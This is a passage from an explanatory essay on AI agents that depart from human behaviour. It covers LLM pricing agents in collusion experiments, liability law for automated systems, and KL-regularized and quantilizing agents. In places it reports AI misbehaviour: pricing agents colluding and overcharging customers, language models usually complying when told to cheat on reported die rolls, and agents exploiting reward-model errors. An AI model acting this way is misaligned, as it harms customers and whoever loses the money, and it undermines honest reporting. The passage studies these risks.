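| GPT only | −15 | −11 |
| One of each | 2 | 94 |

The GPT row shows why harm to customers needs to be measured separately from sellers' profits. Those sellers earned less than they would have under competition, so a regulator looking only at profits would find nothing wrong. But their prices had drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers were worse off than under a cartel.

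Profits across all the mixed markets were not significantly lower than in the single-model ones. The market with one seller from each model was close to competitive, but the one with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92 on the profit scale, higher than either the all-Gemini or the all-Claude market. Lee used one set of instructions and small models, and the ranking of models will change as providers release new ones.

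A developer also cannot predict the harm from how cooperative a model is in general. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on a range of games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in single-round versions. GPT-5 Nano is also the model in Lee's GPT row, where its sellers harmed customers without cooperating at all.

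Training an agent on explicit values might be a better solution. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to balance its own interest against Kant's principle of acting as one would want everyone to act. When pairs of identical agents competed on price, GPT-4o without this training charged the most and the Kantian version charged the least.

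The low prices are surprising because, if "everyone" means the two sellers, each would want both to charge the monopoly price. The principle protects customers only if "everyone" includes them, and nothing in a two-player training game ensures that. Each condition also had only three runs, so the low prices may not be a reliable effect of the training.

### Are people worse at colluding?

Replacing people with agents will raise prices if agents collude more easily than people do. Werner (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared people and Q-learning programs in the same market. Markets were more collusive when programs set the prices. With two firms, prices rose or stayed level each time a program replaced a person. With three firms, programs weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

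By contrast, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that Q-learning programs tended to cooperate less than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, particularly when cooperation was risky. The role of risk may partly explain the conflict with Werner's result, since collusion isn't always risky. In the market with two firms, for example, a firm that holds back alone earns 15 instead of 16, so it risks little by trying to collude.

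Prices can also fall when people and programs set them together. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), some participants could hand their pricing to a program that had learned to collude, and others received its advice and could overrule it. Prices in both groups were lower than among people who set prices unaided. So a program's collusion with copies of itself does not reliably predict how it will behave in a market that includes people.

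People's behaviour may change too. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against programs that either mimicked people or maximised profit, and found that the type of opponent affected how people cooperated. So a developer can't assume that human sellers will collude as much as before once some of their rivals are machines.

All these experiments simplify real markets. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this about their own, in which the same two firms face the same demand for 300 rounds. A real shop faces new competitors, changing costs and customers who remember being overcharged. The best evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. As Lee reports, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only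 one had. This evidence comes from a real market, though the study can't show exactly what the software did.

Where people do collude less, their failure to collude is worth keeping. It is an error from the sellers' point of view, because they give up 4 points that a little more patience or trust would have earned them, but preventing it would take 14 points from their customers. A developer who studied only sellers would treat the behaviour as a bias and train it out of the agent.

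This argument supports competitive prices, and supports copying people only indirectly. Human sellers also form cartels, and an agent that learned from their records could learn to do the same. The competitive price is a better target than human conduct if the developer can measure it. Otherwise, pricing as independent human sellers do is a reasonable fallback.

Customers can be harmed even when rival sellers don't cooperate with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which a platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

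### Bots that helped by being slightly random

An agent can also benefit other people, and the one that helps them most may be neither human-like nor optimal for itself. Shirado and Christakis (2017) demonstrated this with a colouring game played by 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 players. Each player picked one of three colours and could see only the choices of players linked to them. The group succeeded when no two linked players had the same colour.

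Groups can get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. In a simpler version with two colours, four players in a line have chosen red, green, green and red. The two in the middle clash, but if either changes colour, they will clash with the player at their end instead, so neither has a reason to move. If the second player switches to red anyway, they still have one clash, but it is now with the first player, who has no other neighbour and can resolve it by switching to green. The line then becomes green, red, green, red, with no clashes.

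In most of the networks, three of the 20 players were bots. Some bots always chose the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, while others did the same except in 10% or 30% of their moves, when they picked a colour at random. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected, least-connected or random positions. Bots that made 10% of their moves at random and held the best-connected positions cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds in all-human groups to 103.

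With three more people in those positions instead of bots, the group would have worked at its ordinary human speed. Neither the bots that always made the best local move nor the noisiest bots produced the same improvement. People with no link to a bot also benefited, because the bots changed how people played with one another. A developer who measured only the bots' own clashes would have concluded that the noise was a fault.

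The experiment suited random behaviour unusually well because everyone wanted the same result, a wrong colour did no lasting damage, and the next move could correct it. Random moves would be much harder to justify where one bad action can injure someone. Human errors that an agent might learn by imitation are also no substitute for the bots' random choices, which were independent, because many people make the same errors.

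### Do bystanders want machines to follow human norms?

People affected by an agent may also care how it behaves, whatever the outcome. Malle and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, asked 316 people about a runaway train in a mine. Either a repairman or a robot could divert it, killing one miner and saving four. People expected this sacrifice more from the robot than from the man, and blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the man, but still blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

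This suggests that people hold machines to a different norm, but later studies gave mixed results. In 2016, Malle and colleagues found the difference again when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not when it showed a humanoid one. The same year, Komatsu reported that Japanese students applied the same norms to people and robots. But in 2021, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that people in Japan and the United States judged robots in much the same way, and that both groups blamed robots for failing to act. The difference seems real in some conditions, depending on the robot's appearance and perhaps on who is asked.

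People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Lu and colleagues reproduce results from a survey in which people, on average, thought it more appropriate for a car to save the most lives than to protect its passengers, but were more willing to buy one that protected its passengers. Surveys of an agent's customers are therefore a poor guide to what bystanders would accept.

Even a good survey of bystanders can't replace measuring harm. Shoppers who pay a collusive price usually don't know that a lower one was possible, so they may approve of the agent that overcharges them. Surveys are more useful when people object to the behaviour itself, such as a robot pushing through a queue.

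### What to find out about the people outside the deal

A developer should start by listing everyone the agent's actions could affect. For a pricing agent, this includes customers, rival firms and their staff, and people who stop buying because of the price. This last group is easy to overlook because they no longer appear in the sales records. For a delivery robot, the list includes pedestrians and drivers.

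The developer then needs to measure the effect on each group separately, because the total can rise even when one group loses a lot. Suppose an agent earns its owner 20 more and costs each of 15 neighbours 1. The total rises by 5, but every neighbour is worse off.

The trial has to cover enough of each local market for the harm to show. A software company could give its pricing agent to one petrol station in each of 40 towns and see no change in prices, because no town would have two stations using it. If the German result is a guide, the company should give the agent to every station in 20 of the towns and compare their prices with those in the other 20. It should also record which rivals already use similar software.

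Finally, the developer should find out whether the people affected can refuse, or whether someone will compensate them. A customer can refuse a high price only if another seller charges less, and collusion prevents that. Neighbours of a noisy delivery robot may be unable to avoid the noise without moving house.

Compensation is possible only if the gain exceeds the harm. If the robot saves its owner 10 a night and its noise does 3 of harm to the neighbours, the owner could pay them 3 and keep 7. This is a good argument for the robot if the owner actually pays, and a much weaker one if the owner only could. The two colluding firms couldn't compensate their customers from what they gain, because they gain 4 and the customers lose 14.

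## Who answers for an agent that departs from human practice?

People harmed by an agent may have to sue for compensation, and the court then has to decide whether the agent behaved acceptably. One possible standard is what people usually do in the same job. American courts have traditionally given common practice much more weight in medicine than in shipping, so following it is a better legal defence in some fields than in others.

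### When common practice is too careless

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day and two of the barges sank. The evening forecast had predicted strong winds, but the radio receivers on the tugs weren't working. They belonged to the tugs' masters, because the owner, like all but one of the towing companies on that coast, didn't supply any.

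Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that careful conduct is usually common conduct, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required. He also found that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some didn't. Lawyers often overstate the case slightly by citing it as one in which an entire industry's custom was too low.

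Human conduct still helped decide the case. Four other tows had turned in at the anchorage that day, partly because of an earlier and milder forecast. Hand treated this as unusually good evidence of what impartial experts would do. He gave little weight to the equipment most companies supplied, but a lot to what masters did after hearing a forecast. An agent's developer could make the same distinction, because well-informed practitioners are a better model than those who lack a cheap tool.

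Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, later proposed a general test. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and struck a tanker's propeller. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. According to Hand, an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss if the accident happens (L). Leaving it out is negligent if:

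B < P × L

Suppose that cycle couriers who corner at normal speed each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a £300,000 accident, so the expected loss (P × L) is £30 a year. Cornering more slowly would prevent these accidents but take each courier ten minutes a day, or about £500 a year in wages, so normal speed is not negligent. A delivery robot that corners in the same way might need only a software fix. If the fix costs £2 million and the company has 100,000 robots, that is £20 per robot, and leaving it out is negligent. A company can therefore be negligent for letting a machine do what a person may reasonably do, because preventing the same harm often costs much less in a machine.

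The formula needs numbers that courts rarely have, including a price for an injury. Hand himself left open whether a barge needs an attendant at night, and suggested that custom, rather than the formula, might settle this.

### Medicine's deference to custom

American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customary methods of their own branch of the profession. Judges and jurors are less able to tell which treatment a patient needs than whether a tug needs a radio. There have been exceptions, such as *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a court in Washington State held that it was negligent for eye specialists to follow their profession's practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma.

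The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" that summarise and sometimes revise the law courts have developed. In May 2024 it approved its first restatement on medical malpractice. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) quotes the new standard as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*, a law-school text, says that customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it.

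The restatement changes less than it may seem to. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains that prevailing practice still counts, but juries can sometimes override it if it falls short of contemporary standards. The restatement also endorses evidence-based guidelines but doesn't settle how to handle their varying quality. It isn't binding, and Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025) notes that states may adopt it to different degrees and at different times.

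Under a strict custom rule, a hospital could answer almost any complaint by showing that most doctors would have done the same. Where a court follows the restatement, the patient can reply that competent doctors should have known better. This makes shared mistakes riskier for an agent that copies doctors. It also gives an agent that departs from custom a fairer hearing, though someone still has to show that its choice was competent.

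### Should the yardstick be a person or a machine?

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose judging an automated driver as courts judge a human one. If it does something that would be negligent in a person, its manufacturer would be liable. British law on self-driving cars uses a similar standard, that of a "competent and careful" human driver. The main advantage of this approach is that an injured person doesn't have to find a fault in millions of lines of code, but only has to show what the car did and that a careful driver would have done better.

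Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), worries that the law discourages people from switching to safer machines. Manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if they were careful, while a human driver usually pays only for carelessness. If a supplier proves that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would make it liable only for negligence too. Once such machines are common and practical to use, he would make them the standard for everyone, so a person who did the job by hand would be liable for accidents that a machine would have avoided.

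The two positions differ most over an agent that is safer overall but fails in situations where no person would. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 serious crashes a year in a city, and one company's self-driving cars cause 40 on the same journeys.

| Crashes by the self-driving cars | Does the company pay under a human standard? | Does it pay under a machine standard? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in which the car hits a parked fire engine in daylight | Yes | Only if comparable systems would have stopped |
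| 20 in which someone steps out too suddenly for a person to react, but a rival's car would have stopped | No | Yes |
| 10 that neither a person nor any existing system could have avoided | No | No |

Under the human standard, the company can't excuse the fire-engine crashes by pointing to the 60 crashes it prevented. That seems right, since a surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still liable for leaving a sponge in one. But the human standard gives the company no legal reason to prevent another 20, even if the fix is cheap.

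The machine standard does give it that reason but could fail the people in the fire engine. If every manufacturer's system has the same blind spot, comparing the car with other machines would make the crash look normal. A court could still find, as Hand did, that the whole industry had lagged. Abbott's later stage is also hard on human drivers, some of whom may be unable to afford the safer car.

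A better rule might make the company pay if either a careful person or a comparable machine would have avoided the crash. The company would then pay for up to 30 of the 40 crashes. This would not necessarily keep the safer cars off the road, because if negligence caused 70 of the 100 human crashes, human drivers and their insurers would have paid for those 70.

### What European law asks of software

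*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, uses neither yardstick. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software now counts as a product, including software used over the internet, but non-commercial open-source software is exempt. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

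Several rules make this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. A car driving into a parked fire engine would probably qualify. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

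The Directive is less helpful to the person who stepped out suddenly. Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so she couldn't win just by showing that a rival's car would have stopped. She would have to persuade the court that people are now entitled to expect a car to stop in that situation. Nobody yet knows how courts will decide this, or how much a company's good overall record will count.

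A manufacturer that can still update its software after the sale also can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose later, if the cause was an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. It does have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence.

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover money lost in a bad deal. Customers who overpay because pricing agents collude, or a defendant jailed by a judge who followed an algorithm's recommendation, would generally have to rely on another law.

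EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The rules apply to products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The text said "after 9 December" until the EU corrected it in May 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the rules into national law by late summer. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its new law on 27 October. The German law goes further than the Directive by letting courts order disclosure from third parties, such as a company's software suppliers.

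Other countries were later. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December. People injured in a country that misses the deadline may be unable to rely on the new rules against a private company until that country's law is in place.

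The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted liability rules for AI and a leading centre-right member said existing law was enough. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a national decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets people harmed by AI obtain evidence and sue the liability insurer directly. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

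### Whom do people blame?

Jurors don't necessarily blame people the way legal theory predicts. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as mock jurors. Each read about a doctor who received advice from an AI system to give either standard or non-standard care. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

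When an AI system recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors less harshly if they had accepted the advice. When it recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Jurors seem to have given credit both for following standard practice and for following the AI, and a doctor who received unusual advice could not do both.

The participants answered alone and online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors to argue with, so real verdicts may differ. But the result suggests doctors are safest with a system that recommends what they would have done anyway. A hospital worried about lawsuits could prefer such a system even if another would be better for patients.

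Responsibility also affects what people ask agents to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people report die rolls for money, with higher numbers earning more. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, only 12–16% chose full honesty. People who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated less than those who chose a goal, perhaps because writing the rules made it harder to ignore what they were asking for.

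The researchers also compared language models with human assistants. When told outright to cheat, people often refused, while the models usually complied. Forbidding the models to cheat reduced the cheating but did not always eliminate it. This is a reason to copy people, since a human assistant's reluctance protects whoever would lose the money. It also shows why instructions are a poor record of responsibility, since a user who asks only for profit has never told anyone to lie, and the developer can say the same.

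### Why familiar conduct protects the operator

Human-like conduct is easier to defend for practical reasons. Experienced practitioners can testify that they would have done the same, and jurors can imagine themselves in the agent's position. A company whose agent does something strange has to explain a method its own engineers may not fully understand. If the method fails, people can easily see which familiar alternative would have worked.

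When courts judge an agent by custom, matching human practice can leave the person harmed worse off. Suppose radiologists miss 30 of every 1,000 tumours. An agent that copies them misses the same 30, and none of those patients can win a claim. A second agent misses only 15, five that radiologists also miss and ten that any radiologist would have seen. Those ten patients can sue. If each is awarded £200,000, the operator pays £2 million. It would have paid nothing had it used the first agent, which misses twice as many tumours.

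The ten patients still have a legitimate complaint, because radiologists would have found their tumours. Refusing to pay them would make the better agent cheaper, but at their expense. A fairer rule would keep their claims and also let the other agent's 30 patients argue that the operator should have used the better system. The operator would then no longer benefit from copying a known mistake. Until courts accept such claims, being easy to defend is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

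### What to settle before departing from practice

The operator first has to establish who will pay if the agent causes a loss. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a human agent who is authorised to spend $100 on an overnight delivery and spends $150. That person may have to pay the extra $50. Software can't pay damages or go to prison, so the loss falls on its user, its developer or the seller. The operator can look for gaps in responsibility by describing three plausible accidents to every company involved and asking each who would pay. If they all name someone else, the agent isn't ready to be used.

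Someone also has to keep a record that explains the agent's decisions. A language model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice, so the record should include what the agent observed, which options it had, and the exact software version. An investigator can then rerun the decision with one detail changed. Under the Product Liability Directive, most claims expire after ten years, so deleting these records after six months would make many claims harder to resolve.

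People affected by a decision need a way to appeal it to someone with the power to change it. The number of appeals is a poor measure of whether this works. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 100 people appeal and 40 succeed. If reviewers then check 500 of the decisions that nobody appealed and find ten wrong, there are probably about 200 mistakes among the other 9,900. Most people with a good case never appealed, perhaps because they didn't know they could or couldn't tell that the decision was wrong.

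The operator should justify each kind of departure separately. Suppose a medical agent departs from normal practice in 400 cases. In 300 it orders an extra test, which helps 40 patients and harms five. In the other 100 it skips a usual test, which helps five and harms 12. If the harms are about as serious as the benefits, the agent should order the extra tests and stop skipping the usual ones, even though its departures overall help 45 patients and harm 17.

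## Can an agent stay close to human behaviour and still improve on it?

An agent can stay close to human behaviour and still improve on it if its developer sets how much extra value justifies an unusual action. In board games and simulated traffic, agents with a slight bias towards human behaviour have often done better than both pure imitators and agents with no such bias. But the method can fail badly when the estimate of value is wrong.

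### Choosing how far to depart

Suppose couriers who find a customer's gate locked wait 70% of the time, phone the customer 25% of the time, and cut through a neighbour's yard the other 5%. The delivery company estimates that these actions are worth 1, 2 and 4 points, based on the time they save. A robot that copied the couriers would usually wait, while one that maximised points would always cut through the yard.

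A human reference policy is a model of how likely people are to take each action. A human-regularised agent starts from these probabilities and raises the ones for valuable actions:

agent's probability ∝ human probability × exp(Q/λ)

Here Q is the estimated value of the action, λ sets how closely the agent keeps to human behaviour, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. At λ = 4, multiplying the three human probabilities by 1.28, 1.65 and 2.72 gives 0.90, 0.41 and 0.14, which rescale to 0.62, 0.28 and 0.09.

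| | Couriers | Robot at λ = 4 | Robot at λ = 1 | Robot at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (1 point) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Phone (2 points) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Use the yard (4 points) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Average value | 1.40 | 1.57 | 2.55 | 3.74 |
| Distance from couriers | 0 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 2.37 |

The robot becomes more likely to choose a rare action than a common one when the rare action's extra value exceeds λ times the natural logarithm of the ratio between their human probabilities. Couriers wait 14 times as often as they use the yard, and the logarithm of 14 is 2.64. The yard is worth 3 points more, so the robot prefers it once λ falls below 3/2.64, about 1.14. An action that no courier takes keeps a probability of zero however valuable it is, so this robot can't add a fourth option.

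The last row of the table shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ agent's probability × log(agent's probability / human probability)

The KL divergence is zero if the robot copies the couriers exactly, and about 3.0 if it always uses the yard. The formula gives the agent the probabilities that maximise average value minus λ × KL. At λ = 1, the robot scores 2.55 − 0.68 = 1.87, compared with 1.40 for copying the couriers and 1.00 for always using the yard.

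### Learning to play Diplomacy with people

The best-known tests of this idea use Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. Players reveal their orders simultaneously, and they usually need each other's support even though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves. Players share the points from each game, so the average score is one-seventh of the total, or about 14%.

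*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, an agent trained on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six agents trained on human data. Like the self-play agents in Overcooked, DORA had apparently learned conventions that worked only among its own copies.

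*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reintroduced human play with a method called piKL, which starts with a network trained to imitate recorded games. On each turn, the agent takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from this network and simulates the turn many times. It tracks how well each action does against the other players' choices and uses the formula above to shift probability towards the better ones.

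At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a version with no pull towards human behaviour and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. These values of λ look small because scores run from 0 to 1. An action worth one more percentage point becomes 1.1 times as likely at λ = 0.1, but about 22,000 times as likely at λ = 0.001.

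The same paper found that looking ahead can make a model that imitates people more accurate. The Maia model trained on chess players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves alone and 54.3% when combined with a search that stayed close to it. With some settings, the combined model also won over 90% of games against Maia alone. Strong players plan, and a model that only imitates them seems to miss some of that planning. These results came from recorded human games and matches between programs, so they don't show how people would respond.

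*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then tested agents against people. The agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play while being pulled towards a policy that imitated human players. During training, it assumed that players had different values of λ, so some would stay closer to human habits than others. When choosing its own moves after the first turn, it used a very low λ of 0.0001. It therefore expected other players to act like people but gave itself much more freedom to depart from human play.

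The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. Each of the four agents played 50 games.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards people | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
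| BRBot | Finding the best reply to an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

The ranking also adjusts for opponents' strength and starting positions. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so DORA clearly did worse than the two Diplodocus agents, but the gap between the Diplodocus agents and BRBot could be chance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this, although Diplodocus also beat BRBot in a larger test against other programs. They think BRBot overestimated how often people blunder. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

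*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a similar method. It uses a range of λ values to model players of different skill, then trains a second agent as a partner for them. The anchor, a model that imitates people, stays fixed throughout training because it could otherwise drift away from human conventions.

### Half an hour of human driving

Driving agents trained by self-play have a similar problem. Their training doesn't favour either side of the road, and they may drive very close together because each acts as if the others will react as it would. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars to reach a destination, with a penalty for departing from human driving. They used about half an hour of human driving, from 200 recorded scenes of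 nine seconds each.

They then placed each agent in 10,000 new scenes where the other cars replayed recorded human journeys. Agents with the penalty collided in 14.7% of trials, compared with 27.3% for self-play alone. A pure imitator collided about as often, at 14.4%, but reached its destination in only 44% of trials, compared with 76% for the agents with the penalty. The agents also didn't copy all the flaws in the data. When the researchers replayed the recorded human actions in the simulator, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time. In self-play on the training scenes, the agents left the road only 2–4% of the time.

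The driving penalty reverses the order of the two sets of probabilities in the KL divergence, which changes what it penalises. In Diplomacy, the penalty averages over the agent's actions, so it penalises the agent for doing things that people rarely do. In driving, it averages over people's actions, so it mainly penalises the agent for abandoning common human actions. Jacob and colleagues used both directions in different games and didn't find the choice critical.

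In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a faster simulator and about 60 years of simulated driving. A car trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human data caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitator trained on 52 days of driving. Its collisions were also less severe. 2.0% of them involved a change of speed above 15 mph, compared with 23.3% for self-play alone, although the 2.0% figure comes from very few crashes.

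Half an hour of human data hardly changed the overall success rate. The car completed 96.8% of scenes without hitting anything or leaving the road, compared with 96.7% for self-play alone. It collided less often but left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes rather than 0.6%. More human data didn't clearly help either, since the at-fault rate with 30 hours was 0.8%.

The benefit is clearer in how the cars drove. Cars trained by self-play alone took 3.8 seconds on average to finish a scene, while those with the human anchor took 6.4 seconds, kept larger gaps and gave way more often. The reward didn't specify any of this behaviour. But replayed cars can't react to a car that behaves unexpectedly, so neither study shows how these agents would perform among real drivers. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate also rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

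### Quantilizers and hidden harm

The points for using the yard don't include the damage to the neighbour's flowers. A developer can't subtract a harm they haven't thought of, but they can limit how much more often the agent causes it than people do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with a quantilizer, which ranks the actions people might take by estimated value and picks at random from the best fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

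With q = 0.1, the delivery robot chooses only from the best 10% of what couriers do. Half of that 10% is using the yard and the other half is phoning, so the robot does each half the time and never waits. Its actions are worth 3 points on average, more than twice the couriers' 1.4.

Taylor's bound follows from the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people. Suppose an action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative. Then:

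agent's expected cost = Σ agent's probability × c(a) ≤ Σ (human probability / q) × c(a) = people's expected cost / q

At q = 0.1, the robot therefore does at most ten times as much hidden harm as the couriers. If each trip through the yard does 20 points of damage and the other actions do none, the couriers cause an average of 1 point per delivery, and the robot causes 10, the most the bound allows. A robot that always uses the yard causes 20. After subtracting the damage, the quantilizer scores −7 points and the couriers score 0.4, so the bound limits the harm but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

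The bound is more useful when the hidden harm is rare among people. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. In a heap of 1,000, a random pick is rotten 0.1% of the time. A random pick from the 100 that look best is rotten at most 1% of the time, but the single best-looking apple could be the rotten one. *when to use quantilization* argues that developers may forget some possible failures but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. That is plausible for a courier's damage to a yard, but less so for a bias that a whole profession fails to notice.

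Quantilizers also work badly in repeated decisions. If the robot uses q = 0.1 separately at each of three steps, a harmful sequence could become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it is among people. The robot could instead choose from complete three-step plans, which would keep the limit at ten times. Its developer would then need a good model of how people plan.

Another objection is that the agent gives up too much performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting how hard an agent optimises would restrict all its planning, and that the gain in safety probably wouldn't justify this. The Diplomacy results partly answer the objection, since pulling the agent slightly towards human play raised its score. But it probably scored higher because it fitted in with human-like players, so an agent that works alone may only lose performance.

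### When the human anchor fails

Developers often use a KL penalty to keep a language model close to its base model while they train it to produce answers people prefer. They hope the penalty will make up for errors in their estimate of those preferences. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that the penalty can work. If they are heavy-tailed, the model can get an extremely high estimated value even with the penalty, without doing any better than the base model.

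To see why, suppose an agent moves 1% of its choices to an action that people almost never take and whose value is overestimated. The table compares bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1 point and heavy-tailed errors that exceed x points with probability 1/x³.

| How often people take the action | KL divergence | False gain with bell-curve errors | False gain with heavy-tailed errors | Square root of χ² |
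|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million times | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
| Once in a billion times | 0.15 | 0.06 | 10 | 316 |

At λ = 1, the KL penalty is larger than the false gain from bell-curve errors but much smaller than the gain from heavy-tailed ones. The agent would therefore exploit the heavy-tailed errors, even though 99% of its behaviour would look normal. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors in the reward models they tested, but warn that future models may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

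The last column uses χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which penalises rare actions much more heavily. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it to set a minimum for the true improvement. If r is the correlation between estimated and true value in human behaviour, and both gains are in standard deviations of that behaviour, then:

true gain ≥ (estimated gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

For the delivery robot with r = 0.5, this guarantees a gain of about 0.13 standard deviations at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, it guarantees nothing, although the estimated gain is twice as large. Over a series of decisions, the measure compares how often people and the agent end up in each situation as well as what they do there, because one unusual turn can take a robot somewhere no courier goes.

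The bound still depends on a good model of human behaviour. Suppose a courier would never climb a fence, and an imitator has seen 98 deliveries without a climb. A standard rule for estimating the chance of an event not yet seen, (0 + 1)/(98 + 2), gives 1%. If the robot wrongly scores climbing 10 points above everything else, at λ = 1 it will climb 99.6% of the time. If it used the courier's true probability of zero, it would never climb.

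*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a more cautious imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability given by any still-plausible model of the person. If the courier never climbs fences under one of these models, the robot won't either. When too few actions remain, the robot asks for help. The paper acknowledges that this continuing need for human oversight could be a serious drawback, and a robot that often had to ask its owner for help wouldn't save much time.

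### Setting λ and q

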